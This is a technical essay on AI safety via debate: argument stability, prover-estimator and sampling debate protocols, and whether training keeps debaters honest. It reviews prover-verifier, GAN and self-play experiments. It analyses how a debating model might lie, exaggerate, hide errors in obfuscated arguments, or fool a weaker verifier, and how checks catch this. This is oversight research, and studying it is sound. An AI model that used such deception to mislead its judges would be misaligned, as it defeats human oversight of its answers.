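An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, even if the errors are correlated. For example, a claim might be true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority requires reversing a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If the answers for a random quarter of the supporting studies are always wrong, each answer is wrong with probability 0.25 but the majority is always overturned, so ρ = 4. An argument with q steps that must all be true has ρ = q.

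Stability protects an honest Alice from a Bob who denies the truth. If Bob gives a true claim a probability of 0.3 and ρ = 4, his later estimates can be consistent with this only if he is off by at least 0.175 on some subclaim, which Alice can then pursue. By contrast, in an argument with 100 necessary steps, he could be off by just 0.007 on each, and the next round would reveal hardly any of his error.

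The July 2026 version corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint. In the preprint, Bob estimated the probability of each subclaim given that the ones before it were true, and the definition of stability used these conditional probabilities, which led to an error. The corrected definition uses the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and joined the paper as co-authors.

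*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) described the earlier version for a wider audience. It reported a proof that, under the old definition, a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. The revised paper leaves open when stable arguments exist. Its safety guarantee doesn't depend on them, since Bob can still defeat an unstable false argument, but the protocol also rejects true answers that have only unstable arguments. Commenting on the 2025 post, Beth Barnes objected that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step, and that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post.

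#### What pulls the debaters back

The rewards show how well the honest equilibrium resists small departures. Suppose ρ = 4, there are three levels of subclaims, and Bob knows the truth. A correct opening answer earns Alice 1/256, and a wrong one earns her nothing. The stakes in later rounds are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Honesty is therefore strictly better for Alice, but its advantage is small compared with the largest rewards in the game.

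Bob can try to reduce Alice's opening reward by giving a true answer a probability of 90 per cent when he knows it should be 100. This saves him a tenth of 1/256. But if Alice says his estimate is too low, and his later estimates are accurate, he loses a tenth of 1/64, which is four times as much. So he gains by understating only if Alice catches him less than a quarter of the time.

Once Bob's estimates are accurate, however, Alice earns nothing on average from judging them, whatever she says. This is the lying-and-checking game with free checks and the roles swapped. Alice's checking rate can drift along a line of honest equilibria, which ends where she checks a quarter of the time. If she checks less often than that, Bob starts to doubt true answers, which weakens Alice's reason to give them.

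### A follower that has to keep up

When Bob cannot find the truth himself, his best estimates depend on how Alice argues. Suppose each of her false arguments splits into two subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which in a given debate. If the first subclaim is false half the time and Bob gives it a 50 per cent chance of being true, Alice cannot exploit his estimate. If her arguments change so that the first subclaim is false 70 per cent of the time, she can call his estimate too high and gain 0.2 of the stake on average until he adjusts.

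Bob's estimates may therefore be right for one version of Alice and wrong for the next, so the theorem guarantees honesty only in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice leads and Bob replies to the strategy she has settled on. If Bob stopped learning while Alice kept changing, his replies would still be fitted to her old strategy.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates in which he is close to his best reply. In an invented example, each of Alice's updates raises the share of arguments in which the first subclaim is false by 0.01, and each of Bob's updates closes 5 per cent of the gap between this share and his estimate of it. The gap settles at about 0.19 if they get one update each, and at about 0.034 if Bob gets five for each of Alice's.

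The theorems on unequal learning speeds support this advice near a resting point, because when the follower learns fast enough, the only resting points that attract are those where it is making a local best reply. But the honesty theorem requires Bob's reply to be nearly as good as that of any estimator up to a certain size, and extra gradient steps may leave him at a reply that is only better than nearby replies. The advice also leaves open how many updates are enough. Irving wrote in the comments on the 2025 post that the two debaters need similar abilities, because Alice could hide things from Bob if she were much stronger. A developer who trains Bob faster would therefore also have to keep Alice from becoming much stronger than him.

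If both debaters could randomise over whole strategies, the choice of leader would matter less. In a zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, a leader's best mixed strategy is also a Nash strategy. In the earlier example of the plain and bold arguments, the two equilibria differed because neither player could randomise. A network of fixed size may be unable to imitate a random choice between very different networks, so this equivalence may not hold for debaters.

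Some evidence suggests that a follower doesn't always have to keep adapting. *debate with self play best of n optimization* approximated training by drawing many outputs from a model and keeping the one that scored best. On coding, puzzle and formal-proof tasks, optimising the side that proposes answers against a fixed critic did as well, within the margin of error, as optimising both sides. But selecting among a model's existing outputs can't produce a kind of argument that the model never makes, so the critic had less to adapt to than it would in a long training run. *When Debate Fails* trained language models with the prover-estimator protocol and found that they settled on degenerate strategies.

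### Sampling a subclaim to contest

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose rules under which Bob doesn't need to adapt to Alice. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. These answers must imply her main answer under a rule that both sides accepted in advance. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for the next round. In the final round, a human judge checks the last claim, and Alice wins if she answered it correctly.

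The paper illustrates this with a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one of the papers she counted at random, and has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a wrongly counted one. Now suppose she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. A single mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it. He wins by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

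For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. He makes the total weight as small as possible while ensuring that the weights add up to at least 1 over every set of answers whose reversal would overturn Alice's conclusion. This total is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, which equals ρ in the corrected definition of argument stability. If it exceeds the limit in the rules, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form one of those sets, so he picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. After d levels, he catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

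The debaters can repeat the debate until a false answer is almost sure to fail. The table shows how the required number of repetitions depends on how lopsided the evidence is, for three levels of majority votes over many papers.

| Share of papers that Alice says support the claim | ρ | Debates needed to catch a false answer with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.25 | 33 |
| Two thirds | 4 | 191 |
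| 55% | 11 | about 4,000 |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | about 374,000 |

Li and colleagues prove that better rules could not greatly reduce the number of verdicts needed if verdicts are the only human judgment the rules can use. Even a checker that sees the whole tree of claims needs at least about 0.9·ρᵈ verdicts to be right 95 per cent of the time, if all the bottom claims are different. That is about 58 verdicts in the second row of the table and 112,500 in the last. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano describe are of the sensitive kind, so checking them still takes many verdicts under any such protocol.

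#### In what sense honesty is dominant

A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues claim that honesty is dominant for both debaters, and this holds for Alice under their conditions. If she can find a decomposition that is not too sensitive and knows the right answer to every claim in it, she wins with certainty against any Bob. This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate is an average over a distribution of questions. A change in the mix of questions during deployment therefore does not weaken Alice's guarantee.

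Sampling by the rules guarantees Bob the most against an unknown Alice, but another strategy can do better against a particular Alice. If she always hides her error in the fifth subclaim, a Bob who always picks the fifth catches her every time in a one-level debate, while a Bob who samples may catch her only a quarter of the time. Sampling becomes nearly dominant only if the debaters repeat the debate often enough that it catches almost every false answer, since no other strategy can then do noticeably better.

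Honesty also stops being dominant for Alice when the evidence is close. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, the limit on ρ is 4, and there is one level of subclaims. If she reports this truthfully, she loses at once for making a sensitive argument. If she says that 66 papers support the claim, the argument passes, and Bob finds one of her 16 false entries only 24 per cent of the time. If she gives the wrong answer by saying that only 33 do, Bob samples from the 66 she rejects and catches her 26 per cent of the time. Rewarding single debates would teach her to exaggerate, and the wrong answer would earn almost as much reward as the right one. With many repetitions, both false reports would lose, as the truthful one does, so she would have no reason to prefer the truth. The theorem excludes such questions by assuming that an honest argument within the limit exists.

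### Whether a dominant strategy is easier to learn

Li and colleagues write that training for dominant-strategy equilibria is "much more stable and tractable" in practice than training for Stackelberg equilibria. Their paper is purely theoretical and gives no proof, training experiment or citation to support this claim.

A small model gives the remark some support. Let x be the probability that Alice lies, q the probability that Bob checks as the rules prescribe, and c the probability that checking catches a lie. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. An honest Alice always wins, so lying lowers her average payoff by cq, and checking raises Bob's by cx. Under replicator dynamics, the log odds of lying change at the rate −cq and the log odds of checking at the rate cx. Neither player learns to move away from the prescribed strategy, whatever the other does. The same holds for any number of strategies,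 because the log odds of a dominant strategy against any other change at a rate equal to the difference in payoff, which is never negative.

This result holds however fast each debater learns, so it no longer requires a follower that keeps up. Lying never has a higher payoff than honesty here, which rules out the cycle in the lying-and-checking game, where lying spread as soon as Bob checked less than half the time.

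Against an honest Alice, Bob loses whatever he does, so his reward doesn't move him towards checking. The dynamics keep (1 − x)(1 − q) constant, where x is the probability that Alice lies and q the probability that Bob checks. Lying dies out from any start at which Alice is sometimes honest and Bob sometimes checks, but Bob's final level of checking depends on the start. If Alice starts by lying half the time and Bob by checking 10 per cent of the time, he ends up checking 55 per cent of the time. If she starts by lying 1 per cent of the time, he stays close to 10 per cent. Honesty with full checking is a dominant-strategy equilibrium but not an attracting point, because if Bob's checking is reduced while Alice is honest, it stays reduced.

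Once lying has died out, Bob's checking rate drifts at random, as it did in the earlier game when checks were free. Under the same noise assumptions, it falls from 90 to 10 per cent within about 425,000 updates in half of all runs. The risk that lying returns depends on c. In a single debate with ρ = 4 and three levels, c may be as low as 1/64. At that value, if noise affects Alice in the same way, the odds of lying have about a one in 650 chance of ever rising tenfold when Bob checks 90 per cent of the time, and about a 49 per cent chance when he checks 10 per cent of the time. With 191 repetitions per answer, c is at least 0.95, and the chance is negligible even at 10 per cent checking.

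If checking lowers Bob's reward, he steadily checks less, much as before. Alice then has no reason to prefer either honesty or lying, so she starts lying again only if noise or some other reward leads her to. If she does, she wins almost every debate while Bob relearns how to catch her lies.

The protocol has a simple remedy for this. Bob's prescribed strategy is a fixed procedure that requires no knowledge of the answers, so a developer could write it as a program and train only Alice. Her training would then be ordinary optimisation, with no learning opponent to cause cycling. But the program needs an exact rule for how the subclaims bear on the conclusion. Arguments in ordinary language rarely come with one, so a model would probably have to supply it, and that model could also learn undesirable behaviour.

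Gradient learning does not always find a dominant strategy, even when Bob's strategy is fixed. In the model above, learning adjusts the probabilities of complete strategies, but training adjusts a network's weights, and the path to the best strategy may pass through worse ones. In the first invented game, fully developed deception is a dominant strategy for Alice, but gradient play that starts near honest play never reaches it.

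## Measurements in trained networks

Whether two trained debaters would return to honest play after a disturbance depends on the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian J, which a training curve does not show. A developer could estimate the eigenvalues directly, or disturb the debaters and see whether further training restores honest play. Freezing one debater and training the other shows whether the pair is at an equilibrium, but not whether that equilibrium is stable.

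### Estimating the eigenvalues

For two debaters with a billion weights each, J has 4 × 10¹⁸ entries, which is far too many to store, but automatic differentiation can multiply J by a vector without writing J out. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by J turns it towards the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and standard routines recover several of those eigenvalues from the products. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) used this method on networks that generate images. Its formula gives products with the transpose of J, which has the same eigenvalues.

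A small eigenvalue of J can decide stability. Suppose J has the eigenvalues 5 ± 20i and −0.01. The routine finds the first pair, whose real parts are positive, and can easily miss the −0.01, which makes the point repel. It is better to compute the largest eigenvalues of the matrix that describes one whole update, which for gradient play is I − γJ, where I is the identity matrix and γ the step size. Its eigenvalues are 1 − γλ for each eigenvalue λ of J, and *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) gives the condition for local convergence that all of them are below 1 in absolute value. With γ = 0.01, the pair becomes a pair with absolute value 0.97, and −0.01 becomes 1.0001, the largest of the three.

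This still takes a lot of computation, because redundant weights produce eigenvalues of exactly 1 and the routine has to distinguish 1.0001 from them. Multiplying repeatedly by I − γJ simulates training near the point, and the component with eigenvalue 1.0001 takes about 7,000 multiplications to double.

Debate adds noise to these measurements because each slope is an average over sampled debates and a judge's votes. Suppose a debater's own curvature in some direction is 0.01, so that moving the debater by 0.1 in that direction changes its slope by 0.001. If one debate gives an estimate of the slope with a standard deviation of 1, a developer needs about two million debates at each of the two positions to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.001, the size of the change. A developer could therefore detect strong curvature and fast growth with far fewer debates than weak curvature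 and slow growth.

### Freezing one debater

Buhl and colleagues proposed checking whether a debater can gain by deviating while its opponent stays fixed. In the debate game with a shared bonus of s = 2, honest play would pass this check, even though joint training moves both debaters away from honest play.

Experiments on prover-verifier games have used this test most thoroughly. In these games a strong prover tries to persuade a weaker verifier of an answer, right or wrong, while the verifier tries to answer correctly. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, trained small networks on images that each contain a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier has to name the colour but sees only part of the image, and the prover tells it where to look. The verifier could have learned to be accurate in training by recognising quirks in this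 prover's messages instead of checking them, so Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and trained the prover further. They also optimised the messages directly, without a prover network. Under these attacks, the verifier was right at least 99 per cent of the time when it accepted the prover's answer, while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover was never right when it accepted.

This is good evidence that the prover had nothing to gain, or at least nothing that these optimisers could find. It does not show that joint training would keep the pair there.

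Anil and colleagues prove convergence for a simpler game. The prover sees a bit and wants the verifier to answer 1. It can send the message "1" only if the bit is 1 and "0" only if the bit is 0, but it can send any of several uninformative messages at any time. If training keeps the verifier slightly uncertain and every allowed message starts with some probability, gradient descent at reasonable learning rates leads the prover to send "1" whenever it can and the verifier to answer 1 only when it receives that message. The result covers large disturbances as well as small ones, but it depends on a proof that the prover cannot forge, and debaters have no such proof. If the prover moves first and expects the verifier's best reply, it learns to send only uninformative messages. Prover-estimator debate also relies on the prover moving first, so its guarantee depends on its different rewards.

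Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained language models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. In each round they trained a verifier on solutions from earlier provers, then trained a prover to write either correct solutions or wrong ones that fool the verifier, depending on its prompt. Afterwards they trained separate provers to attack each frozen verifier and counted the steps until an attack succeeded. Attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers about a hundredth of the prover's size (measured by training compute). Verifiers a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

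The count is more informative than a yes or no, since a developer can rarely rule out every gain. But Kirchner and colleagues reset all weights at the start of each round and carried over only the mixture of solutions used to train the verifier, so their runs cannot show whether a trained prover and verifier would stay where they are if training continued. They report that training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, where "unstable" means that training produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. They could not exclude badly chosen settings as the cause.

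A gain against a frozen opponent may also be narrow. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares joint training of an attacker and a defender with training each against a fixed opponent. The defender trained against a fixed attacker quickly became almost perfectly harmless, but it overfitted to that attacker's methods and did poorly on other tests. In debate, a small gain of this kind would show that the pair is not at an exact equilibrium, which is also true of almost any pair of trained networks. The size of the gain and how soon the opponent could remove it would matter more than whether it exists.

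### Disturbing the pair and resuming training

The most direct test of stability is to change a trained pair of debaters slightly, resume joint training with the same optimiser and learning rates, and see whether they return to where they were. This test needs no second derivatives and includes everything the real optimiser does.

The developer should compare the disturbed pair with an undisturbed copy trained on the same questions, because noise moves that copy too. The comparison should be of behaviour, such as how often Alice overstates and how often Bob objects, since redundant weights can settle at new values without changing what the debaters write. The developer also has to follow both debaters long enough to avoid mistaking a temporary improvement for a recovery. In the game with s = 2, Alice's overstatement shrinks before it grows.

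Random changes to the weights are a poor test of stability. In a network with a million weights, a random change of length 1 has a component of only about 0.001 along any one direction. If that direction is the only unstable one and deviations along it grow at a rate of 0.01, the component takes about 690 units of time to reach 1, or 69,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. A developer would do better to change the debaters' behavior, for example by briefly training Alice to exaggerate or Bob to accept claims without checking. Changes of several sizes would also show roughly how large a departure the training can undo.

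The tests complement each other, because two kinds of resting point that look alike under one test differ under another.

| Resting point | Eigenvalues of J | Training one debater against a frozen opponent | Disturbing the pair and resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium that attracts | All real parts positive | No gain | Returns |
| Equilibrium that repels | At least one negative real part | No gain | Moves away |
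| Non-Nash attractor | All real parts positive | At least one debater gains | Returns |

### Stable points in generative adversarial networks

The best-known eigenvalue measurements come from generative adversarial networks. Berard and colleagues trained these networks on a mixture of two bell curves, on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, using two common objectives. In each case they took the weights that had performed best during training, checked that the gradients there were small, and computed the largest eigenvalues of J and of each network's own-curvature matrix.

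In most cases the eigenvalues of J had positive real parts, so the point appeared to be locally attracting. But the generator was never at a minimum of its own loss. The loss had negative curvature in at least one direction, so the generator could have lowered it while the discriminator stayed fixed. The same was true of the discriminator on the photographs with one of the objectives. The generators still produced good images, and Berard and colleagues question whether good performance requires a Nash equilibrium.

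The discriminator hides the generator's gain much as Alice's reply hides Bob's in the game with the false claim. In an example by Berard and colleagues, the generator's cost is shaped like a saddle. When the generator starts to move down one side, the discriminator rotates the saddle so that the cost rises in that direction. They compare this to a ball that stays on a saddle because the saddle spins fast enough. The eigenvalues of J in the example are about 0.18 and 0.41 ± 3.27i.

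Their evidence that the end points are not local equilibria is stronger than their evidence that they are stable. One clearly negative curvature is enough to rule out a local equilibrium, but stability depends on every eigenvalue of J, and they computed only the largest ones. Some end points failed even this partial check. With Adam, training on the photographs reached a point where some eigenvalues had negative real parts. This may be because Adam rescales each weight's step, so the eigenvalues of J alone do not determine whether training stays near a point.

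Berard and colleagues also devised a measurement that uses only gradients and so takes less computation. They draw a straight line through weight space from the start of training to the end point and compute the cosine of the angle between this line and the direction of learning at many places along it. The cosine switches sign at the end point if learning heads straight for it, but stays near zero with a bump close to the end point if learning circles it. Every network they trained showed the bump, which is evidence that rotation also occurs in games with more than two parameters. Debaters would probably show it too, and a developer could look for it without computing second derivatives. The bump alone does not show whether the circles shrink or grow.

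Later measurements do not show that adversarial training always ends this way. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019), which appeared the same month, reports both the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Ordinary gradient play seemed to have stopped near a non-Nash point that satisfies the conditions for a Stackelberg equilibrium in one run, and to have reached a Nash equilibrium in another.

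Non-Nash attractors are more concerning in debate than in image generation. Anyone can see whether a generated image is good, so a non-Nash attractor that produces good images is not a problem. A debater's answers are hard to check, and the proofs of their honesty cover only equilibria.

### Drift and collapse in language models

Language models that train against each other sometimes move away from good behaviour. Published accounts often call this instability, but the causes are not always the ones that J describes.

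Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, trained GPT-4o provers and GPT-4o-mini verifiers to decide whether short programs were correct, using debate and several other protocols. In debate, the verifier accepted too few programs at first, and eight rounds of training made this worse. They traced the problem to the training data, which included only the exchanges in which the verifier had been right. If half the programs are correct, and the verifier accepts 40 per cent of the correct ones and rejects 90 per cent of the faulty ones, only 31 per cent of the exchanges kept for training end in acceptance. The next verifier therefore learns from too many examples in which rejection is the right answer.

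Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's verdict with the true answer in some exchanges and varied that share over training, a method they call "stabilised" training. This largely stopped the drift and improved the worst-case results of every protocol, including debate. But they too retrained the models from scratch in every round, so the result concerns a bias in how they chose examples, not the stability of a point the debaters had reached. The method also needs known answers for at least some questions.

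Self-play without debate gives stronger evidence of an unwanted attractor. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained one language model both to invent small programs and to predict their output. In some runs the model's reward for a prediction was the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer, right or wrong. When the training data included only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from 14 per cent to 67 per cent. Without this filter, the model learned to give the same wrong answer across attempts, and within about 200 steps its reward was near the maximum and its accuracy below 1 per cent.

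The reward suggests why learning would lead to such a consensus. If 15 attempts agree and one differs, the odd one earns 1/16 and each of the others earns 15/16, so learning removes the exception even when it is correct. Pu and colleagues call the collapse "irreversible", but each of the seven configurations they compare keeps the same filter setting throughout training. Testing the claim would require restoring the filter after the collapse and resuming training, a version of the disturbance test. Restoring the filter alone would probably not help a model still rewarded for agreeing with itself, but rewarding correct answers might.

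The early signs were also easy to miss. When the filter let through 5 per cent of the programs that should have failed, the gap between reward and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test problems collapsed only when it let through 40 per cent. Developers of debate could watch for a similar gap by including questions with known answers and comparing the judge's verdicts with those answers.

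*R-Diverse* (2026) describes "cross-iteration mode cycling" in systems where one model writes questions for another to solve. The training requires variety only within each batch, so the question-writer later returns to the same kinds of question. This resembles play that circles an equilibrium, but it could equally happen because nothing discourages old questions. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring how the two models respond to each other.

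### Prover-estimator debate on reading questions

The experiment closest to the theory of honest equilibria is Hannah Guan and Charles Hou's *When Debate Fails*, published in June 2026. They trained language models with the prover-estimator protocol on QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate starts from the claim that a particular answer is correct. At the end, a stronger language model, standing in for the human judge, checks the last subclaim several times and takes a majority vote.

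Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters but did not share weights during training. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. The estimator learned in every iteration from its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. The prover learned only in every fifth iteration, for at most 20 updates, and was penalized for straying from the original model. Guan and Hou later repeated the training with models of three and eight billion parameters.

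Training had very little effect. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief rises above zero. Its divergence from the original model stayed almost constant, and Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. The larger models did no better, with the estimator's score still fluctuating widely and the prover's reward staying near zero. In a sample debate from the model with three billion parameters, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout.

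From this, Guan and Hou conclude that equilibrium incentives "do not reliably translate into learnable equilibria" under gradient-based training. This is a fair conclusion about whether these models learned the honest strategy, but it does not show that an honest equilibrium is unstable. The prover barely moved from its starting point, so it neither reached an equilibrium nor left one, and its training gives no information about behavior near one. The flat divergence also makes it hard to accept that the agents converge to "degenerate strategies", at least for the prover.

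Two debaters continually adapting to each other cannot explain why the estimator failed to improve, because its opponent was almost stationary and it was trained by ordinary supervised learning on labels from the stronger model. More likely explanations are the ones Guan and Hou list among their limitations, including small models, noisy verdicts and subclaims that drifted away from the question. These explanations fit poorly with their claim that the failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale". They also report no held-out answer accuracy and no comparison with the two simpler methods they describe as baselines, so their results do not show how much worse prover-estimator debate was than the alternatives.

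Guan and Hou's game also differs from the zero-sum game in the theory. They trained the estimator only to be accurate, and gave the prover extra reward for arguments that led to correct answers. These changes are sensible, but they mean that even if the debaters had reached a differential Nash equilibrium, it would not necessarily have been attracting under gradient learning.

Guan and Hou propose to fix the problems one at a time. They would first make the verdicts reliable, then train the estimator until it is well calibrated, then train a prover against the frozen estimator, and only then train both together, with many estimator updates for each prover update. The third stage would test whether the prover can find a profitable deviation. None of the stages tests stability, but the last could be extended to do so. A developer could also skip the search for the equilibrium and use supervised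 training on known answers to build an honest prover and an accurate estimator. Starting joint training from that pair, with small disturbances, would show whether the debate rewards keep the prover honest and the estimator accurate.

No one seems to have published estimates of the eigenvalues of J for a debate-trained language model, or the results of perturbing such a model and resuming training to see whether it recovers. The perturbation test would be easier to do first, since it needs only the training system that a debate experiment already has.
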